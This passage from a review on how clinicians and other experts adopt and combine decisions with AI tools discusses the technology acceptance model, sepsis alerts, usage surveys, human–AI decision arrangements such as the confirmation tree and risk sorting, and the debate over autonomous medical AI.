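Davis tested the two scales on 152 users of four office programs. In one study, usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they used a program, and in another it correlated at 0.85 with how much they expected to use it. The correlations for ease of use were 0.45 and 0.59. Once he took usefulness into account, ease of use explained little more, so he suggested that ease of use affects use mostly by making a program seem more useful. William King and Jun He (2006) pooled 88 later studies and found coefficients of about 0.5 from usefulness to intention to use, 0.5 from ease of use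 to usefulness, and 0.2 from ease of use directly to intention. A coefficient of 0.5 from usefulness to intention means that someone one standard deviation above average in perceived usefulness is likely to be half a standard deviation above average in intention.

Among clinicians, perceived usefulness reliably predicts acceptance of a technology, but perceived ease of use often has no direct effect. Richard Holden and Ben-Tzion Karsh (2010) found this pattern when they reviewed studies of the technology acceptance model in health care. In one of the larger studies, Paul Hu and colleagues (1999) surveyed about 400 hospital doctors in Hong Kong on telemedicine. The model explained roughly 44% of the variation in the doctors' intentions to use it, and ease of use had no significant effect on those intentions. Hu and colleagues suggested that ease of use mattered little because doctors learn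 new systems quickly and have staff to help them.

The main weakness of this research is that much of it links one questionnaire answer to another. People who tick "likely" beside "this system would improve my performance" will tend to tick "likely" beside "I intend to use it" because they want to be consistent or like technology in general. If these tendencies account for 30% of the variation in each answer, the two answers will have a correlation of 0.3 even if the belief has no effect on the intention. Detmar Straub and colleagues (1995) compared how much people reported using a voicemail system with the use recorded by the computer. The two measures were only weakly related, and users' beliefs predicted their reported use much better than they predicted their recorded use.

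Early intentions to use a tool also only partly predict later use. Davis, Richard Bagozzi and Paul Warshaw (1989) asked 107 business students, after an hour's introduction to a word processor, whether they intended to use it. Their intentions correlated 0.35 with the use they reported 14 weeks later, accounting for about 12% of the variation in use.

### Usefulness case by case

The questionnaires ask about a system in general, but an expert meets it one case at a time. Each case shows the expert something about what the tool adds and what it costs:

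net benefit = extra findings × value of each − false flags × cost of dismissing each

An extra finding is one that the expert would have missed working alone. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 cases a day, the software puts one false flag on each, and she takes 30 seconds to dismiss a flag. She loses 50 minutes a day. She will probably accept that if the software also shows her a tumour she would have missed every morning, but probably not if it does so only twice a year.

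The same software may have excellent published results because its developer measures accuracy per spot. If it examines 200 harmless spots on each scan and wrongly flags one, it classifies 99.5% of them correctly, but it still interrupts the radiologist with a false alarm on every scan.

A high detection rate can mislead in the same way, because it includes everything the expert would have found anyway. Suppose that 100 of the radiologist's 1,000 cases over ten days contain a real abnormality and that she finds 90 of them alone. The table compares two imaginary tools that each put one false flag on every case. It assumes that she recognises a real abnormality once a tool points to it.

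| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Detects, of the 90 she finds alone | 90 | 30 |
| Detects, of the 10 she misses | 1 | 8 |
| Overall detection rate | 91% | 38% |
| Time lost to false flags | 500 minutes | 500 minutes |
| Time lost per extra finding | 500 minutes | About 63 minutes |

Tool A would score much higher than the weaker tool in an ordinary test of accuracy, but in the reading room it is nearly useless, and the weaker tool is eight times as useful. Such differences may partly explain why the chest and breast radiologists at Urbanside held opposite views of their tools.

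Experts judge a tool's usefulness from memory, and some outcomes are easier to notice than others. They see false flags every day. A rare catch is memorable and can convince a whole department of the tool's value, while abnormalities that both the expert and the tool miss don't affect the judgement. A tool that mostly agrees with the expert may also seem useful because agreement is reassuring, even if it never changes a report.

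### Sepsis warnings in use

Sepsis warning systems are a good test of this account because hospitals have logged what happens after each alert. Sepsis can kill within hours, so an alert is most useful when it comes before the clinician suspects the disease.

In an independent check of the Epic Sepsis Model, Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) found that it raised alerts for 6,971 patients. Of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis, the model identified 183 whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time. Clinicians who responded to every alert would have had to assess about 38 patients for each one whose treatment was late. Some of the other alerts were correct, but the clinicians already knew about the sepsis.

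How useful an alert is also depends on who receives it. Jennifer Ginestra and colleagues (2019) surveyed nurses and prescribing clinicians at a Pennsylvania hospital shortly after a machine-learning system had sent them a sepsis alert about a patient. Among the nurses, 42% found the alert helpful and 30% said it had changed the patient's care, compared with 16% and 9% of the prescribers. The prescribers were much more likely to have suspected sepsis already (40%, compared with 13% of the nurses). Both groups were responding to the same system, so the accuracy of the alerts cannot explain the difference.

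The best-documented case of high use is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed and five hospitals adopted. Katharine Henry and colleagues (2022) found that it had identified 82% of sepsis cases. Doctors or other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated, or about three in eight. The rate for the Epic model is about one in eight, though the two rates are based on different standards.

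Patients with sepsis had their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it, confirmed it later or never addressed it. This association probably overstates the effect of the alerts, because a clinician who answers an alert promptly may be prompt in general, and obvious cases are easier both to confirm and to treat. Henry and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, but could not adjust for everything the clinicians saw at the bedside.

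### Why decision-makers do or do not use AI

When deciding whether to use a tool, people consider more than its usefulness to their own performance. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) distinguish adoption, the voluntary and consistent use of a tool, from reliance on its recommendations. They interviewed 16 people in the United States: six in medicine, four in journalism, four in public health and welfare, and two in law. Eleven were practitioners and five were researchers who had worked closely with practitioners.

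They grouped the reasons into four factors: the decision-maker's background, their perception of the AI, the consequences for themselves, and the effects they expect on others, such as patients or employers. Usefulness in Davis's sense falls mainly under perception of the AI, but changes in workload also count among the consequences for the decision-maker. Several participants named poor integration with existing work as a barrier, and one doctor thought that even a little extra effort could be prohibitive in a field prone to burnout. Participants were more optimistic about low-stakes administrative tasks, where mistakes do little harm and the time saved is obvious.

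Participants said that journalists, lawyers and public-health staff used software to find and organise relevant documents, but the doctors said their colleagues seldom used it for patients' histories, although it could have saved them a lot of reading. This is partly because some results are easier to check than others. One public-health worker who asked an AI for spreadsheet formulas knew at once when an answer was wrong, because the formula did not work. A doctor who receives a summary of a patient's history has to read the history to find out what is missing.

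A lawyer in the study said that associates get to know the whole case by reading every document, and that they miss out on this knowledge when software saves them the reading. Measures of accuracy don't include this loss. Whether the lawyer finds the software useful depends on whether the task was only to find the documents or also to learn from them.

Sixteen interviews can show reasons but not how common each one is. Yu and Talwalkar found many of the 58 people they contacted through articles those people had published about AI, so the participants had thought about the subject more than most of their colleagues. Doctors' habits have also changed since then. By November 2026, nearly half of the primary care clinicians in an American survey had used AI to summarise or retrieve information from medical records.

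### From occasional use to routine

Someone still has to read a useful alert, decide whether it matters and act on it. At first people improvise these steps. A routine forms when they settle who does what and in which order, so nobody has to decide each time whether to consult the tool.

Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins (2020) describe this process in *Repairing Innovation*, a study of Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system at Duke University's hospital. The hospital had nurses on the rapid-response team watch a screen of patients at risk, rather than sending the warnings straight to the emergency doctors, who already received many alerts. When the system raised a warning, a nurse read the patient's record and telephoned the doctor, who decided whether to treat. The nurse then checked that each step of the treatment happened on time.

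The official procedure left out much of the nurses' work. A nurse would phone a doctor in another department, often about a patient the nurse had never seen, because of a score neither of them could explain. The nurses learned to gather the facts before calling, choose a moment when the doctor could listen, and phrase the warning so that it didn't sound like an instruction. Elish and Watkins call this repair work because it mended the disruption the system had caused. It also changed how useful the system was to the doctors, who received a short call from someone who had already checked the record instead of another alert on a screen.

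An established routine can keep a tool in use for reasons other than its usefulness. The hospital has assigned staff to the routine, colleagues notice when someone skips a step, and new employees learn it as the normal way to work. The bone-age tool at Urbanside filled in part of the report automatically, so radiologists saw its estimate in every case whether or not they valued it.

### A hiring system that brought the experts back

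In the technology acceptance model, users form an opinion of a finished system. In *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, Elmira van den Broek, Anastasia Sergeeva and Marleen Huysman (2021) describe a case in which the system and the experts' work changed together. They spent two years observing developers build a machine-learning system to help a large international company choose among job applicants.

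The developers first aimed to get the company's hiring experts "out the loop". They expected an algorithm to learn from data which applicants would do well, without the influence of recruiters' habits and prejudices, so they had to leave the experts' opinions out of the system.

But the system also had to suit the company's actual hiring, so the developers turned back to the experts. A model that predicts good employees needs examples of good employees, and developers can't get a definition of "good" from the data alone. If the examples come from managers' appraisals, for instance, the model learns which applicants managers would rate highly, along with any prejudice in those ratings. Someone who knows the work has to judge whether that is a sensible target.

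As the developers and recruiters worked with the system, both groups began to examine how they reached their own conclusions. A recruiter who has always preferred a certain kind of applicant may be asked for evidence and find there is none. A developer may find a pattern in the data and need a recruiter to say whether it matters for the job. Van den Broek and colleagues call this mutual learning. It led the developers to alternate between excluding the recruiters' knowledge from some parts of the system and including it in others.

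Hiring came to depend on both the algorithm and the experts, a hybrid practice that neither group had planned. By then the experts had helped to decide what the system should measure, so they were no longer judging an outsider's product. Involving experts like this may make a system useful more reliably than persuading them that it already is. However, the study covers a single company, and an ethnography can show how a practice arose without showing whether the company hired better people. Experts who have helped to build a system may also become less willing to see its faults, as the fashion company's staff may have been when they took reassurance from the colleagues behind the opaque model.

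### Whether belief produces use or use produces belief

The hiring study makes it hard to assume that perceived usefulness simply comes before use. A doctor may use a tool because she thinks it helps, but using it may also lead her to think so. Both could also have a common cause, such as a head of department who praises the tool and checks that people open it.

Some evidence suggests that use comes before perceived usefulness. In every field Yu and Talwalkar studied, participants said they grew more positive about AI as they saw more of it, especially where their organisation supported it. In the study of TREWS, clinicians who had dealt with an alert before were more likely to respond to the next one, and to confirm it when the patient had sepsis. They might have learned from experience that the alerts were worth reading, or they might have been more willing to respond from the start.

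Surveys of current users add a further distortion, because people who find a tool useless stop using it. Suppose 100 doctors try a tool and 40 keep using it. If 36 of those 40 find it useful, along with 6 of the 60 who stopped, the share who find it useful will be 90% in a survey of current users and 42% among everyone who tried it.

Experiments could test each direction separately. A hospital could test whether use changes belief by requiring a random half of its doctors to consult a tool for a month, then asking all of them how useful it is. It could test whether belief changes use by showing a random half the tool's local record of extra findings, then counting how often each doctor opens the tool. The count has to come from the software's log, because asking the doctors would bring back the problem with the questionnaires.

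If using a tool makes people believe it is useful, a compulsory trial period will win over sceptics, but it may also win them over to a bad tool. Seeing the outcomes may not correct the mistake, as Vinas and colleagues found with physicians and meaningless labels. A hospital therefore needs to count the extra findings and false alarms itself before it treats its staff's growing approval as evidence that a tool works.

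### How many clinicians use AI

The great majority of American clinicians now make some use of AI at work. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports November 2026 results from the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America. Of 1,007 clinicians, 89% had used AI for work in the past year (margin of error ±3.3 percentage points), but only 20% had received any formal training in it.

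Most of this use does not involve a recommendation about a patient. The table gives the uses that primary care clinicians reported.

| Use of AI | Share of primary care clinicians |
|---|---|
| Information about medications | 78% |
| Information about symptoms or conditions | 76% |
| Reviewing test results or images | 53% |
| Writing clinical notes | 50% |
| Preparing patient instructions or visit summaries | 49% |
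| Summarising or retrieving medical records | 47% |
| Recording and transcribing appointments | 45% |

Reviewing test results most resembles the decisions studied in experiments on reliance. Even for this task, the survey shows only that clinicians consulted an AI, so a clinician who consults one daily and rejects every recommendation would count as a user.

Clinicians' use of AI has grown quickly. In late 2024, half of 1,267 primary care clinicians said they had used AI for at least one task at work, according to Waldren (2025), in *Survey*. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). It found that 81% used AI, more than double the share in 2023, according to O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. The share of physicians who use AI several times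 a day rose from 10% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* (2026), though that survey had only 355 clinicians and its sponsor sells software to hospitals.

Reported rates of AI use depend heavily on how the question is worded and who is asked. In a separate Gallup survey of the whole American workforce, 41% of healthcare workers used AI at work and 13% used it daily, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists*. Many of these workers do not diagnose or prescribe.

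Many clinicians use AI without fully trusting it. Wyanoke Group's *New Study Finds AI Adoption Accelerating Among Health Care Providers* (2026) describes a survey of more than 600 American health professionals, in which 70% used AI in their practice and nearly half of those users did so for decisions about patients. Yet 81% of the professionals had only moderate to low or very low trust in it. A doctor can sensibly use a tool she only half trusts to look up a drug interaction if she can check the answer in seconds. She needs training more when the AI proposes a diagnosis. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* (2026) reports that 92% of the physicians in the AMA's survey wanted more training.

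Clinicians may also misjudge what their patients will accept, one of the considerations that Yu and Talwalkar identified. In the West Health-Gallup surveys, 56% of 5,330 adults said they would be comfortable with an AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if their doctor could change or overrule them. Only 36% of doctors thought that most of their patients would be comfortable with this. A doctor who avoids using a useful tool for fear of upsetting patients may therefore be overestimating how many would object.

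## Ways of combining expert and AI decisions, and their results

The way an organisation combines expert and AI decisions determines which mistakes people have a chance to catch. Usually the AI advises and the expert decides. A doctor, for example, may see the AI's answer together with the case, or only after writing down her own. An organisation can also keep the two decisions separate, or give the expert and the AI different cases.

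| Arrangement | What happens | Protects against | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The expert sees the AI's result before or with the case | Findings the expert would miss | The expert may search less and accept wrong results |
| Expert first | The expert decides, then sees the AI's result and may revise | Losing the expert's own view | More time; experts often cling to their first answer |
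| Separate decisions | Neither sees the other's answer, and a fixed rule combines them | Either one swaying the other | More expert time when they disagree |
| Sorting by risk | The AI's score decides how much expert attention a case gets | Time wasted on easy cases | Fewer people check cases the AI wrongly scores as low risk |
| Abstention or handover | The AI gives no answer on some cases and the expert decides alone | AI errors on cases it is likely to get wrong | The expert gets the hardest cases without help |

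### Whether the AI or the expert should go first

Asking experts to decide before they see the AI's recommendation preserves their independent view, but it does not necessarily produce better decisions. Peng Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 studies from clinical settings. Clinicians gained more from AI when they saw its output together with the case than when they made a first judgement without it. This may be because people follow the AI more readily when they have no first answer to defend, which helps if the AI is usually right. The result may also reflect other differences between the studies, including their tasks and AI systems.

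In a trial led from Stanford University, *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of whether the clinician or the AI gives an opinion first. They asked 70 clinicians to diagnose written cases with a customised language model. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, with some clinicians seeing the AI's opinion first and others giving their own first. The AI then wrote a synthesis of where the two agreed and disagreed, with comments on both.

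In the preprint *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 75% on average with conventional resources, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The gains over conventional resources were 9.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6), respectively. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant (p = 0.22). That p-value implies an interval from about 2 points in favour of the clinician going first to about 8 points in favour of the AI going first, so the trial doesn't settle which order is better.

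The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the score of the clinicians who used it. The preprint concludes that customising a consumer language model for collaboration can improve diagnosis. But the trial compared the customised model with conventional resources, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the customisation.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Both versions of the Stanford design let one party's answer influence the final judgement of the other. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a procedure that prevents this:

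1. An expert and an AI each decide the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second expert decides, and that answer is final.

At least one person has always chosen the final answer, and nobody has to judge whether to trust the AI. The procedure's accuracy is:

accuracy = P(expert and AI both right) + P(they disagree) × P(second expert right when they disagree)

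Suppose experts are right in 80% of cases on a yes-or-no question and the AI in 85%. If all their errors are independent, the first expert and the AI are both right in 68% of cases and disagree in 29%. A second expert then decides the cases where they disagree and gets 80% of them right, which adds 23 percentage points and brings overall accuracy to 91%.

However, experts and AIs often find the same cases difficult. If they are both wrong in 10% of cases, rather than the 3% that independence implies, they agree on a wrong answer more often, and the second expert never sees those cases.

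| | Errors independent | Both wrong in 10% of cases | Same, with a weaker second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68% | 75% | 75% |
| Both wrong | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Disagree | 29% | 15% | 15% |
| Second expert right in disagreements | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Final accuracy | 91% | 87% | 84% |

In the last column the tree does worse than the AI alone. The second expert is just as able as before but is right in only 60% of the disputed cases, because these cases are harder than average and the two experts tend to make the same mistakes. The tree and the AI alone differ only when the first expert and the AI disagree, so the tree is better if the second expert is right in those cases more often than the AI is. In the last two columns the AI is right in 10 of every 15 disputes, so the second expert has to be right in more than two-thirds of them for the tree to do better.

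By the same rule, if experts stay at 80% accuracy and all errors are independent, the tree beats the AI until the AI's accuracy reaches about 94%. When experts tend to make the same mistakes as each other, the AI overtakes the tree at a lower accuracy.

The tree needs little expert time, using an average of 1.29 experts per case in the independent example. A majority vote of three experts, in which the third votes only to break a tie, uses an average of 2.32 and is right slightly less often (90%).

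### Tests of the tree on real decisions

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing sets of human and AI decisions, covering skin cancer, fake videos, geopolitical forecasts and rearrest. For every pair of people, they took the recorded answers of both people and the AI on the same case and calculated what the tree would have decided. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people in all six sets, and it needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

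But in all six the AI alone was more accurate than the tree, even for rearrest, where it was only slightly more accurate than the average person. People usually agreed with each other more than with the AI, so the second person often repeated the first one's mistake. The tree is therefore most attractive to organisations that have to keep a person in the decision for legal or safety reasons, such as breast screening programmes that already pay two radiologists to read each image.

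An organisation using the tree can also choose which errors to avoid by moving the threshold above which the AI's probability counts as a "yes". With a threshold of zero, the AI's answer is always yes, so one expert's yes is enough to make the final answer yes, which suits screening for a dangerous tumour. With a threshold of one, the AI's answer is always no, so the final answer is yes only if both experts say yes, which might suit a risky investment. Thresholds in between give intermediate results.

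These tests reused existing answers and were not run in a working department. In practice, a second doctor who knows that a colleague and an AI have disagreed may look more carefully than the people in the datasets did, or may guess which answer came from the AI and defer to it.

### Separate decisions compared with advice

In their second study, Berger and colleagues compared the tree with giving a person the AI's advice. The tree did better on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled advantage of 4.5 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3).

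The tree did better because of how it settled disagreements. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only about a third of the time, but an independent second person chose the AI's correct answer in 71% of such cases. The second person was worse at resisting the AI's mistakes, rejecting its wrong answer in 47% of cases, compared with 80% for people who already had a correct answer. Since the AI was right in 77% of all cases, the tree gained more from its correct answers than it lost from its mistakes. The advantage would disappear for an AI that was right only slightly more than half the time, if the tree's effects on right and wrong answers stayed the same.

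These figures imply that the second person and the AI were each right in about 62% of disputed cases. The weaker second expert in the example above is therefore realistic, and on average the tree should have performed about as well as the AI alone.

Even when the AI's advice came with explanations, the tree was more accurate than people using that advice in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. Those three involved spotting fake hotel reviews. People were barely better than chance at this task, so a second person's opinion added almost nothing.

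The tree used a second person in between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the people with advice worked alone. Some of the tree's advantage may therefore come from the extra opinion. A fairer test would also let the advised person consult a colleague in the same share of cases.

The tree's results depended heavily on the second person. When the first person was a weak performer, the tree did 17 points better than advice if the second was strong, but about a point worse if the second was also weak. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors make the first decisions and reserve its senior doctors for disagreements. The senior doctors would regularly see difficult cases, and the juniors would still practise deciding without help.

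Separate human and AI decisions can also be combined for open-ended diagnosis. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which adding one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved the group's accuracy. When the AI models failed, people often knew the right diagnosis. Groups with several people and several models did best.

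### Sorting cases by risk

Bringing in a second expert for every disagreement takes a lot of expert time when disagreements are frequent. Sorting saves time by using the AI to choose which cases need more attention. The best evidence comes from MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

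Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists in the AI group made 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. Those radiologists still found more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0), with almost the same rate of false positives (1.5%, compared with 1.4%).

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. Jessie Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported a more reassuring result, a 12% lower rate of cancers between screening rounds in the AI group. But the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not show that AI prevented any of these cancers.

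MASAI tested the arrangement as a whole, so it doesn't show which part of it helped radiologists find more cancers. The marks on the images may have helped, a high score may have made radiologists look harder, or they may have had more time for difficult cases. The trial also had no group in which the AI decided alone. A radiologist still read every image, so a woman with a wrongly low score had one reader instead of two.

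Other systems remove that reader too. According to *Beyond autonomy*, an article in a radiology journal, the software ChestLink reports 36.4% of normal chest X-rays without a radiologist and has a sensitivity of 99.9%. If 600 of a clinic's 1,000 X-rays are normal, the software would report about 218 of them, which radiologists would no longer have to read, and it should miss fewer than one of the 400 abnormal ones. But its sensitivity may be lower at this clinic than it was in testing, and nobody would look at the X-rays it missed. The clinic could guard against this by having a radiologist read a random sample of the X-rays the software has cleared.

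### When the AI hands a case over

An AI can also decide the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to experts. The accuracy of this arrangement is:

accuracy = share the AI decides × its accuracy on them + share the experts decide × their accuracy on them

Suppose the same AI, which is right in 85% of cases, works with experts who are right in 80%. The AI's confidence is high in about 60% of cases, and it is right in 95% of those but only 70% of the rest. The experts are right in 75% of the low-confidence cases. If they decide those cases and the AI decides the others, overall accuracy is 87%. That equals the tree's result when errors overlap, and it needs an expert in only 40% of cases.

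This works only if the AI is less confident in the cases where it is likely to be wrong. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, it will be right in 85% of the cases it keeps, and the experts will be right in 80% of the cases they get. Overall accuracy is then 83%, lower than the 85% the AI would achieve by deciding every case. Agarwal's radiology team reached a similar conclusion about dividing cases when it calculated how best to use radiologists and AI.

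An AI that only advises can also withhold advice that is likely to be unhelpful. In the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, withholding advice affected self-rated experts and other people differently. Roughly half of the 455 participants learned that their AI would advise only when it estimated that its advice would be useful. On two of the eight decisions, it displayed "No advice available". The other participants received advice every time. The researchers counted how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

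| | Advice every time | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 115 people who rated their expertise highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other 340 people | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among the other participants was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two groups' responses was. There were three times as many participants in this second group, so the two changes nearly cancelled out overall. A hospital that measured only the average would conclude that abstention had no effect, even if abstention had led some of its most sceptical doctors to use the system again.

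Two decisions differed for the group that always received advice, because the AI recommended an alternative even to people who had already chosen an equally good option. This could have irritated the self-rated experts, which may explain part of the difference. On the last two decisions, participants who had already chosen a good option counted as accepting advice if they switched to another equally good one, so higher acceptance did not always mean better decisions. The participants were also people who felt confident about money rather than professionals.

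### Why two comparisons give different answers

Whether experts and AI do better together depends on the comparison. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared each combination with the person alone and with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. They expressed the differences in standard deviations to combine results from different tasks. The analysis by Liu and colleagues allows the same two comparisons for clinicians. The figures come from an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*.

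| | Compared with the person alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 106 experiments | 0.64 standard deviations better | 0.23 standard deviations worse |
| Liu and colleagues, 52 clinical studies | About 7 percentage points better | Fewer than half of teams beat both members |

The results are compatible because an AI can improve a doctor's accuracy even when the two together are less accurate than the AI alone. If a doctor is right in 75% of cases, an AI in 90% and the doctor with the AI in 82%, the combination is 7 points more accurate than the doctor alone and 8 points less accurate than the AI alone. The comparison with the doctor is relevant to a hospital deciding whether to buy the AI when its doctors will make the decisions anyway. The comparison with the AI is relevant if the hospital is considering letting the AI decide alone. *Why are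 humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) describes how AI alone can outperform people who have access to it in complex medical reasoning.

The second comparison, with the better member alone, is also a harsher test than it looks. If the doctor, the AI and the combination are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance, the combination will score highest in only a third of studies. So finding that fewer than half of teams beat both members does not prove that working together usually does harm. Choosing the better member after seeing the scores also makes that member look slightly better than it is.

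Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people alone were better than the AI, combining the two beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. Combinations did worse than the better of the two on tasks that involved making a decision, but not on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

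Most of these experiments used older systems, and almost all had one person receive advice, so they provide little evidence about trees or sorting. Newer evidence on language models is still thin. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not always do better than the model alone, and it describes the evidence as preliminary. The three studies that measured time did not show that the models saved any.

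### From better decisions to healthier patients

Most of these results concern accuracy on a task, which is only a step towards better health. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance rather than patient outcomes.

In a 2026 trial in Kenya, AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure, the Hindustan Times reports. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025), some of them from OpenAI, had earlier studied a system of this kind across 39,849 visits to 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians worked as usual while a language model checked their notes in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. They had to look at the AI's comments when the signal was red, but they still made the decision. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer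 diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, yet their patients were not significantly more likely to report feeling better.

A correct diagnosis helps only if it changes the treatment and the new treatment works better. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician decides, and others cannot afford the drug or do not take it. Suppose AI corrects the diagnosis of 5 in every 100 patients, and one in ten of those would otherwise have had a treatment failure. A failure rate of 4% would then fall to 3.5%. A trial would need more than 20,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting this, so a non-significant result from a smaller trial does not rule out a small benefit.

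### The dispute over removing the doctor

If a combination does worse than the AI whenever the AI is stronger, doctors may eventually lower the quality of care by staying involved. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors defend this conclusion in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, which the medical journal JAMA published in August 2026. They argue as follows:

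1. AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease.
2. Its lead will probably grow, because AI is improving quickly and doctors who use it may lose skill.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together.
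4. A doctor who stays involved to correct the AI's errors is therefore likely to make its performance worse.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out Emanuel and colleagues' evidence for the first premise. In one study, an OpenAI model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 doctors who reviewed 302 of them. In another, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, but the doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulations, but they also cite a trial with real patients who had type 2 diabetes. Patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The trial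 had only 32 patients and tested a narrow task with a measurable goal.

The second premise's claim about AI's progress is plausible, but the direct evidence that doctors lose skill comes mainly from the Polish colonoscopy study, which had no comparison group. The third premise fits the results of Vaccaro and colleagues and those of the confirmation tree on six datasets, but it describes how people have usually performed and doesn't have to hold for every arrangement. A combination can beat a stronger AI if the doctor's errors differ enough from the AI's, or if the doctor has information that the AI lacks. In most experiments both saw the same written case or image, so the doctor had little information that the AI lacked.

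Emanuel and colleagues also mention chess, in which computers alone had surpassed the best human-computer teams by 2017. But in chess the whole board is visible and the goal is fixed, whereas in medicine a patient may have left something out of the history, or may prefer a shorter life at home to a longer one in hospital.

The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that doctors currently "have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Whyte replied on LinkedIn that Emanuel might be right about the tasks, but that "medicine is not a collection of tasks" (quoted in The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*).

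The association explains this position more fully in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), published the same month, which does not mention the JAMA article. The association accepts that technology will change which tasks doctors perform, and says it does not aim to preserve them all. It says doctors should remain responsible for weighing competing risks, fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals, and stepping in when technology fails a patient. It also wants doctors to help decide which work technology can safely take over. A policy that AMA members adopted at their 2026 annual meeting is stricter and describes AI as an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker".

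Whyte's objection does not undermine the third premise. The framework includes no evidence that a doctor's involvement makes a diagnosis more accurate, and a doctor can discuss a patient's goals without being free to overrule the AI on whether a shadow is a tumour. But Emanuel and colleagues have not shown that better performance on five tasks means better care. In a reply to the article, the physician Sumant Ranji sees a reason for caution in hospitals' long experience of trying to improve care by measuring the processes associated with good outcomes. The Kenyan result supports him, since diagnoses improved without a clear benefit to patients.

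Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla, who co-wrote the JAMA article, runs the AI health company Curai Health, and his co-author Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The association's members would lose work and authority if AI treated patients alone. These interests are a reason to check the evidence closely, but they do not make either argument wrong.

Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a centre affiliated with Harvard Medical School, argued in a 2025 lecture reported by Penn LDI, a health policy institute, that people should move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". They would supervise a system that acts by itself on the tasks it does well, instead of approving each decision. He thinks hospitals have to begin with a doctor in the loop and gradually let the system do more by itself as they learn where that is safe.

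UpDoc, a system cleared by American regulators in 2025, already works somewhat like this. It advises adults with type 2 diabetes on how much insulin to take, within targets and limits set by a clinician, who does not approve each dose. It can also withhold advice or direct a patient to seek help. A hospital could test such an arrangement by randomly assigning patients to a doctor alone, a doctor who approves every AI decision, or an AI working within a doctor's limits, and then comparing the patients' health rather than the accuracy of the decisions. Such trials are hard to run at present because, as the medical reference service epocrates notes in its summary of the JAMA article, American insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, and regulation and liability rules are based on a clinician supervising.

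## How liability and accountability affect acceptance and override

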